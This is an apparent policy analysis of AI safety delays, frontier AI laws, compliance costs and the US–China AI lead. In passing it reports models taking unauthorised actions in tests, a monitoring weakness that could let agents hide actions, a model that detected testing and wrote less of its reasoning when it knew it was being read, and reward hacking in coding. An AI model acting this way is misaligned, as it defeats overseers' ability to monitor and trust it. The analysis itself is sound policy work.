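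On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026) and that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). The pause itself can't have set OpenAI back much more than 11 days. Abandoning a training run could have caused a longer delay, depending on how far along the run was.

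In August, Anthropic also suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and some high-risk training environments after several incidents in which models took unauthorised actions. It later resumed most of the training with better monitoring and isolation, according to Report's *Axios* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of Axios' reporting.

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is different because no incident prompted it. Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

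Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the work behind the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

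Anthropic told investors about the delay a month before the public essay. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it wrote that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to make its weights harder to steal. It listed the delay among its business risks and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

### Who can check the dates

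Tech Trenches, which quotes those passages, argues that outsiders can't check the delay. They never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The blog accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

That seems right, so the prospectus is good evidence that a delay happened, but weaker evidence of how much of it safety measures caused. Large technical projects often start late, and a company whose run would have slipped to December anyway could still attribute the whole delay to safety.

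According to the blog, Anthropic also kept releasing products that customers could buy. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, according to ABC News. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement, but investors evidently weren't alarmed.

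The 14-day waiting period is even harder to check. It covers only research meant to make future models more capable, and exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Anthropic decides which category a project belongs to, and a better method of reinforcement learning might count as either. An evaluator with access to the company's records could see which jobs used the new model during the waiting period. Anthropic now has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, but Tech Trenches complains that Amodei doesn't promise in his essay that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log.

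Outsiders have had more success checking the security work itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

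### Outside testers get days

Axios reported in July 2026 that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to test companies' models, while the companies were describing delays of weeks and months. These testers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer limits requests on that connection, so they quickly used up their allowance and couldn't run large tests before the launch.

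Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A law could guarantee testers a set period. If it raised their time from one week to three, and the launch had to wait for them, customers would get the model two weeks later, but research need not slow down. Raising the limit on requests would also help, and would take no extra time.

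Part of the difficulty is cost. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks that testing just before release comes too late, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. The breach at Hugging Face and OpenAI's September incident both support this view, since neither involved a model that a customer was using. But earlier testing could slow progress more. If a developer has to stop a training run whenever a test goes badly, testing delays training as well as release.

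Extra time also helps only if the tests work, and another month of the same tests might not have helped with OpenAI's Astra. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that about half the time, the model could detect that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

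### From days of delay to days of progress

A delay at one stage is usually not an equal delay to AI progress. A rough way to convert one into the other is to multiply the length of the delay by the share of research speed that the company loses while it lasts:

progress lost ≈ length of delay × share of research speed lost

Almost none of a release delay is lost research time if the staff keep using the model, though lower sales might eventually mean fewer chips for research. OpenAI's September pause is near the other extreme. If it had stopped all the company's research, the full 11 days would have been lost.

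A delay to pretraining lies in between. Suppose that a company starts a run six weeks late, and that the finished model would have made its researchers 5% faster. They have to do without that help for 42 days:

42 × 0.05 ≈ 2 days

The company still gets its model six weeks late. But its researchers keep working during the delay, and the chips can run experiments. The later run can use any methods the researchers invent in that time, so the January model should be better than the November one would have been.

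A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects add up. Suppose that each new model doubles the speed of research, and that the next three models take 80, 40 and 20 days to build without a waiting period. With a 14-day wait, researchers have to use the previous model for the first two weeks each time. They work at half the speed they could have reached and fall seven days behind:

| | No waiting period | 14-day waiting period | Total delay |
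|---|---|---|---|
| Second model ready | Day 80 | Day 87 | 7 days |
| Third model ready | Day 120 | Day 134 | 14 days |
| Fourth model ready | Day 140 | Day 161 | 21 days |

By the fourth model, the total delay is longer than the waiting period. As research speeds up, the wait also adds a larger percentage to the time needed for each model, from 9% for the second to 35% for the fourth.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

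The AI Futures Project has a much more detailed computer model of the same process. In it, AI improves as developers use more compute for training and find better methods. They find those methods through experiments, with the help of AI, and better AI gives them more help, so progress speeds up. To represent a waiting period, the forecasters assume that researchers use AI some weeks older than the best AI the company has trained. They then compare when AI reaches certain milestones with and without the waiting period.

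Lifland reports results for two milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, when AI is as good at it as the best people are. The second, which comes later, is when AI can do nearly all white-collar work. For the pretraining delay, Lifland gives a single figure for the arrival of "dangerous capabilities":

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
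|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities | (same figure) |

So a 14-day waiting period, if kept as AI speeds up, would delay full automation of AI research at least four times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay would delay dangerous capabilities. As in the simpler example, a waiting period delays the later milestone more because more models have to wait before AI reaches it. Two to three days is about 5–7% of six weeks, close to the made-up 5% above.

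A post on the forum LessWrong that compares waiting periods with caps on research compute also uses this model. It gives delays of 37 and 126 days to superintelligence, which comes later in the model than either of Lifland's milestones. These delays are similar to Lifland's and suggest that such rules gain weeks or months. Lifland welcomes Amodei's 60 to 90 days as a good first step but wants a longer period.

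### Is six weeks a lot?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. If the leader is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead, and a rival could use the time to launch a better product and win customers. In Lifland's model, however, the six weeks amount to a few days.

Both can be right because they measure different things. Anthropic may lose six weeks in the competition to sell the best model while AI as a whole reaches dangerous capabilities only a few days later, which would give the world little extra time to prepare.

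Lifland thinks the model's figure is slightly too low because it covers only the pretraining delay, while Anthropic is also moving well over 100 people to safety work. If those people had been doing 5% of the company's capabilities research, losing them for six weeks would add about two days of delay. If they included many of its best researchers, the loss might add a week.

How much a waiting period delays progress depends mainly on how much AI already contributes to research. In its assessment of Anthropic, published in November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that around 80% of the speed-up came from the company's own use of AI. Without that help, Anthropic's pace would fall from 2 times the earlier rate to 1.2 times, a loss of 40%. A 14-day waiting period would therefore set Anthropic back by less than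 six days per model today, and probably much less, because researchers could still use the previous model. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the loss of pace between 18% and 53%.

Delays would matter more if AI took over more of the research. The AI Futures Project thinks full automation is more likely than not in 2027, while Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. The project's estimates depend on that rate of acceleration, and Lifland stresses that each one is the median of a wide range of results.

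The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume a stricter rule than the one Amodei proposed. Lifland applied the waiting period, starting in January 2027, to every small improvement in a model, and called this generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid much of the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. It could also classify more of its research as safety work, which Anthropic's 14-day version exempts.

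## What safety rules cost and bring indirectly

Current AI laws are much milder than the waiting periods Amodei wants. No American state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, and even the European Union's stricter rules don't set a waiting period. Opponents therefore worry more about indirect harms, such as paperwork that slows everyone down and rules that keep growing. Supporters expect indirect benefits, including public trust and better security.

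### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new frontier model by the day they release it.

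SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't prescribe any tests. Most of the company policies that METR compared set conditions for halting a release, and a company that published such a condition and then ignored it would be breaking the law. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's recent revenue. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 can therefore hold a model back only if the developer's current framework commits it to doing so.

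New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027 and copies most of this. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before they can operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not whether the model is safe.

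Illinois requires an annual independent outside audit starting in 2028, which neither of the other states does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the state Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see unredacted documents and report whether the company has complied with the law. They don't decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the company doesn't have to wait for the audit before launching it.

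The EU's AI Act goes further. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of the content it trained them on. Developers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

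Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies that sign the code must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the European market. The Commission can demand access to a model, order a developer to reduce its risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation.

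| Law | Disclosure | Testing | Audit | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | Whatever the developer's framework promises | None | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Same as California | None | No, but the developer must file its details and pay a fee |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Same as California | Every year from 2028 | No, but the developer must file its details and pay a fee |
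| EU AI Act | Documentation, training summary, notice of the riskiest models | Risk assessment before release, under the code | The Commission can evaluate models itself | No, but the Commission can order changes |

An EU order could keep a model from European customers, but it would do less to slow the race with China, because the company could probably still sell the model in the United States and use it for research. The EU AI Office may also struggle to use its powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

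The state laws' rules on model reports and incidents may also miss some very capable models, because they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold. Anthropic still has to publish a framework if it has trained even one model above it.

### What compliance costs

Official estimates for SB 53 cover the state's costs but not the developers'. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. Supporters told the committee that the bill required very little compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. This is plausible because a developer can put the required information in the system card, the document that usually accompanies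 a new model.

New York will pass its costs on to developers. If its office also cost $2 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000. That is more than Wilson's estimate for a full set of safety tests, but trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Illinois's audits should be affordable too, since ten full-time auditors would cost about $3.5 million a year at IFP's rate for government experts.

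Krishnan is more worried about friction. Anthropic provides at least one small example, because its staff now maintain one safety framework for SB 53 and a separate one of their own. But METR estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and SB 53 had been in force all year. They might have improved faster without the law, but it evidently didn't slow them much.

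The three state laws overlap heavily so far, which reduces the risk that developers will face three times the paperwork. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly identical definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a large developer can hardly avoid them.

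Some duplication remains, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to work out how to combine their compliance programmes. A company could follow the strictest version of each rule, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. New York and Illinois also allow developers to follow a federal reporting rule instead, if Congress or an agency writes one at least as strict.

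The EU's code probably requires more new work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The chapter requires a full risk management process before each release and any significant update. A developer that updates its models every few weeks would have to repeat the process often, though it could presumably reuse much of the earlier work.

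One of the EU's simpler duties is showing early signs of trouble. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The summaries may be hard to write, or may reveal things companies would prefer to hide from copyright holders. But until that month the Commission couldn't fine anyone for not publishing them, so the companies may have seen no reason to hurry.

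### Small firms and open-weight developers

The state laws place no duties on a start-up that trains no model above 10^26 operations, and a training run of that size costs about $140 million by the earlier illustration. The claim that these burdens fall on small firms therefore doesn't fit the state laws.

A company that can pay for such a run but has less than $500 million in revenue has only light duties in California. For each new frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't need a safety framework. In Illinois, only large developers have to pay for an audit.

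Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have more reason to worry. Analysts at the data firm PitchBook argue that audits, slower development and complicated rules could keep open-weight start-ups out of the market, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. They offer no measurement of this effect, and the revenue thresholds should protect most start-ups in the three states. The EU exempts some open-source models from some of its basic duties, but not models it considers a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

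Size thresholds don't remove every difficulty for open-weight developers. In its first requests, the AI Office asked companies how they monitor models already on the market. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block a customer. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer usually can't do either. A strict monitoring rule could therefore cost an open-weight developer much more than a closed one of the same size, and might rule out releasing the weights at all.

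### Whether the rules grow

The bills have mostly become narrower before passing into law. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 is narrower than early proposals that included audits and a "kill switch".

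New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois lawmakers ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and moved their bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028, though some duties still begin in 2027. They also clarified the audit rules to address concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

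Krishnan's prediction looks better across the states as a whole. California required disclosure, New York shortened the reporting deadline and added a fee, and Illinois added audits, which had failed in California with SB 1047 in 2024. In November 2025, Alexander expected supporters of AI safety to ask for audits next, and Illinois enacted them eight months later.

California's legislature also wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Lowering the thresholds would weaken the protection for small firms.

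This growth is still far short of the apparatus Krishnan fears. Alexander guessed that audits and chip location checks together might add another 1% to training costs. Even if audits alone added that much, a tenfold compute advantage would barely change. A law that let an agency hold back models would be a much bigger step, because it would take time as well as money.

### Rules for the people who use AI

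Colorado's 2024 act puts its costs on organisations that use AI instead of on frontier developers. If 100,000 of them each spent $5,000 a year on the assessments it requires, the total would be $500 million, twice Alexander's higher estimate for testing GPT-6, and much of it would come from organisations with little money to spare. Alexander also fears that one big company with a good legal team could dominate a market because customers would be afraid to buy from anyone else.

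Like Colorado's act, the EU's privacy law, which Vance criticised in Paris, applies to many small firms. Even a precise measurement of what it costs them would be little help in estimating the cost of a law that covers only a handful of AI developers.

The EU's AI Act covers both high-risk uses of AI and the developers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, but kept the developers' duties in force. The Commission's proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards and the bodies that check compliance would be ready. The difference in treatment gives some support to Alexander's view that rules for users are the heavier burden, at least in the lawmakers' judgment.

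### Trust and adoption

Supporters of safety rules argue that people will use AI more if they trust it. The European Commission (2025) gave this as one reason for the AI Act, warning that a lack of trust could slow adoption by governments, businesses and citizens. If China's best chance is in applications, as Alexander thinks, faster adoption could help the United States more than a slightly better model would.

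Klaassen and McDonald (2026) make the case in more detail in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*. They cite a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. They also report that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and has 18 fully automated port terminals and 27 more under construction. They want rigorous outside testing, more open government and help for workers who lose their jobs.

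But they attribute the gap to people's experience with technology and the economy rather than to safety rules. They think Chinese people trust AI because technology has visibly improved their lives over the past two decades, while many Westerners have seen stagnant wages and broken promises. They also cite an MIT report that found 95% of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss. A business that sees no effect may have little reason to use more AI, even if it trusts the technology.

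Frontier laws also address different fears from the ones Klaassen and McDonald describe. Many people in the West worry about their jobs and privacy, and testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon won't reassure them about either. A better argument for the test is that it might prevent a disaster that would destroy trust in AI altogether, though the survey can't show whether it would.

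### Protection against theft

Alexander also argues that safety rules improve security, because measures that stop a dangerous model from escaping a data centre can also keep out Chinese spies. He called SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation on the books, because it makes companies describe how they protect unreleased model weights.

The final law is weaker than that suggests. A developer has to describe its security and do what it has described, but the law sets no minimum standard. The developer can also remove details from the public version to protect itself. It doesn't have to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident unless the theft leads to death or injury. If Chinese spies copied a model and used it without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to tell California.

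Newer evidence partly supports Krishnan's doubt that Chinese progress depends on theft. DeepSeek, for example, designed its own compute-saving form of attention. Distillation doesn't require stolen weights, since a developer can train a model on the answers any customer receives.

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining partly for security shows that the company takes the threat of theft seriously, but it doesn't show that any theft has succeeded.

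Security might be worth the delay even if theft is unlikely. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Suppose the American lead is six and a half months, or about 200 days, and that a theft would erase it. On average, the delay would then save as much time as it loses if it cut the chance of a theft by about 1.5 percentage points. This calculation overstates the benefit of security, because a thief would get one model but not the ability to build the next, and would still need chips to run it.

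Some supporters of AI safety also want chips to report their location. Alexander cites IFP's projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Location checks that stopped even part of the smuggling could therefore widen the American lead far more than a 1% rise in training costs would narrow it. None of the three state laws requires these checks, so this benefit would have to come from a different law.

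### Harsher rules after a disaster

Alexander warns that governments overreact after a catastrophe. He thinks even a fairly small AI disaster could affect the AI industry the way the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected aviation, and that modest rules now could prevent both the disaster and the overreaction. Two of Krishnan's three examples of rules that grow are aviation security after the same attacks and financial regulation after 2008. Both expanded after something had gone badly wrong, so they fit Alexander's argument at least as well as Krishnan's.

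If there is a 10% chance of a disaster, and the reaction would double the cost of training, the expected cost of the reaction is 10% of training costs. Rules that halved the chance would save 5%, well above the 1% they cost. But if they only reduced it to 9%, they would save 1% and break even. Alexander's case therefore depends on how well the rules work, and a law that mostly requires what companies already do may not prevent many disasters.

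The events of 2026 are some evidence that governments react sharply to a scare. The administration had opposed safety rules, but in June it used export control law to ban two Anthropic models. A federal safety law might have given it a milder option. SB 53 had been in force for five months but didn't prevent the ban. OpenAI disclosed the July breach at Hugging Face, but SB 53 may not have required it to, since the damage was minimal and nobody was hurt.

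### Better products

The fourth claim is that alignment work pays for itself by improving the product. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 before its release improved both the model's alignment and its usefulness. The two can overlap because the same training flaw can harm both. Kaplan warned in December that flawed rewards in training can teach a model to maximize its score or develop the wrong goals, according to IT之家. A coding model that learns to pass the tests without fixing the software is less safe and less useful to the customer.

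Anthropic's larger models also get lower, and therefore better, scores on its automated tests of misalignment. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. So capability and alignment can improve together, but the scores don't show that one causes the other. Kaplan added that the larger models are also better at noticing when someone is testing them, which could make them look more aligned than they are.

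Some safety work makes the product less useful. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, for example, will sometimes block a student's harmless one. Anthropic counted 6% of its research computing as safety work, and that figure excludes projects that helped capabilities as much as safety. Some of the work it counted may still make customers happier, but it may not all pay for itself.

### What has been measured so far

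The changes to the bills are documented. California's cost figures are forecasts and cover only the state. Edelman measured trust in AI but not how a safety law affects it, and Anthropic's scores measure alignment but not whether customers value it. The other questions are still open, including how much friction slows research, how many thefts better security prevents, and whether modest rules head off harsher ones.

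Better evidence should arrive soon. New York will have to calculate the cost of running its law to charge developers for it. California must publish yearly summaries of serious incidents from January 2027, and Illinois's audits will show from 2028 whether companies keep their promises. But none of the three states asks developers how many days its law delayed a model, the figure opponents most need to make their case.

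## How large the American lead is and what a delay does to it

Published estimates of the American lead over China range from roughly three months to a year, mostly because they measure different things. A month's delay uses up a third of a three-month lead, but only a twelfth of a one-year lead.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited that figure to a House committee. Amodei puts the lead at six to twelve months. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months and quotes Sacks as saying "only six to nine months". When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports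 that a joint American and British government assessment put the model closer to six months behind in cybersecurity.

Stanford University researchers gave the lowest estimate, writing in 2026 that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Part of the evidence is Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in March the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. By the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. But someone who asks for help with an email can't tell which model is better at finding security flaws, so the gap on hard tasks could still be many months even when votes are nearly tied.

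Tests with a maximum score can hide a lead too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes earlier work by the same researchers on developers who spend a constant amount on training while the leaders spend ever more. On measures with an upper limit, the cheaper models eventually catch up because the leaders' scores can't rise any further.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market in December. He used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47 points on the firm's index and Claude Fable 5.2 has 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. An 18-point gap can still represent a short time if American scores have been rising fast.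 Tom's Hardware adds that the firm recently changed its methods, which moved Chinese models slightly further down.

Nearly all these estimates leave out models that developers haven't released. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's seven. Nine months is the better estimate of the lead in building the next model, because developers can use unreleased models to help build it. For customers and hackers, who can use only released models, seven or even three months may be more accurate.

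The estimates also look backwards. They measure how long ago American models were as good as China's best are now, not how long China will take to match today's American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 focuses on the second gap because it affects who controls the technology. If a chip shortage slowed Chinese developers next year, they could take ten months to match today's best American model, even if they look only six months behind now.

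China is already ahead for some users. Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* gives the example of people who need a capable model they can run on their own computers without the developer's permission. But few opponents of safety rules have that kind of lead in mind.

### What China gains by following

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down, which may be a better measure than the current gap. The answer depends on how much of China's AI ability is homegrown and how much comes from American models, chips and ideas.

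ChinaTalk's December analysis starts from an IFP estimate of the American lead. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is half as long. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk calls the evidence for this estimate useful but scarce. Much of it comes from experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

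CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer distilling a stronger model can target particular skills by choosing what to ask it. Distillation also saves a lot of compute. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and similar techniques. A follower can train on the solutions these techniques produce without repeating the failed attempts. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

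Chinese developers appear to do this on a large scale. Anthropic reported early in 2026 that three of them had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five firms in five months. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software with little supervision. Agentic coding is also the skill that helps most with AI research.

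ChinaTalk prefers the word drafting, from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. American labs pay high prices for new datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning. A few months later, the sellers offer many of the same products to others for far less. Ideas also spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that all kinds of drafting together are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

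If that is right, China slows down when the United States does, because it has less to copy. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. He banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap with the leader and was unlikely to let ByteDance overtake it.

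Suppose that American developers stopped improving their models altogether, and that IFP's estimates are right. Chinese developers could keep distilling the existing American models and might match them after 6.5 months or a little more. They would then have no better models to copy. With only their own compute, they would have taken until month 13 to reach that level, so they might not pull ahead until then. Amodei says American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead. In this example, they could stop for almost twice the measured lead before China overtook them, though they would lose the lead much sooner. China could overtake them before month 13 if the models it had distilled sped up its research.

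### Converting compute into months

IFP's estimate also gives a rough way to turn lost compute into lost time. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or four doublings. If four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25 months:

months lost ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute before ÷ compute after)

The results below are an illustration and not IFP's own figures.

| Compute lost | Example | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
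| 2% | Alexander's allowance for safety rules | About 3 days |
| 6% | Anthropic's safety share of its research computing | About 9 days |
| 10% | Alexander's figure if he is badly wrong | About 15 days |
| 50% | Half of all research compute | 3.25 months |
| 70% | Larsen and Dean's cut in capabilities research, from 64% of compute to 19% | 5.7 months |

A developer that permanently gave up half its compute would fall 3.25 months behind its old schedule, and the gap wouldn't grow each year, provided its compute kept growing at the old rate. The table covers only lost compute, or money that would have bought compute. If a rule makes researchers wait two weeks for a test result, those two weeks add to the delay, however little the test cost.

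IFP's figure of 3.25 months per doubling is uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI companies' choices, assumes that total compute doubles every six months. If only the quantity of compute mattered, each doubling would be worth six months, and every loss in the table would be almost twice as large. IFP's figure is presumably lower because better methods keep reducing the compute that a follower needs. Even at six months per doubling, 2% comes to about five days.

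The ratio of American to Chinese compute is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total in April at the equivalent of about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, but describes the estimate as reliable only to within a factor of ten, partly because there are no public records of smuggled chips. If China had twice as much compute as IFP estimates, the American advantage would be eightfold, equivalent to 9.75 months.

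Developers' skill at using compute could matter more than either of these uncertainties. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. By the formula above, that difference is worth 19 months, more than the whole American advantage in compute. But the paper also finds that progress at the frontier comes mainly from more compute, and that better methods have their largest effects on smaller and cheaper models. The 61-fold difference is therefore a reason not to treat the table as exact, but it gives little reason to expect China to overtake the United States through efficiency alone.

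### When AI speeds up research

The conversion is least reliable if AI starts to improve itself quickly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, better models speed up research, and a developer needs four times the research compute to double its pace. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to one that outperforms top human experts. Under the paper's equations, halving research compute from the start lengthens this to about 22 months. That delay of about four months is not far from the 3.25 months in the table.

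But the same four months matter far more near the end of the scale. In the model, a developer takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and only three to cover the second. A three-month lead, which is ordinary by today's standards, would therefore mean a very large gap in ability, because the rival would be only halfway when the leader finished.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the length of software task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a country 6.5 months ahead has models that can handle tasks 3.5 times as long as its rival's models can. If the doubling took twice as long, the same lead would mean tasks only 1.9 times as long.

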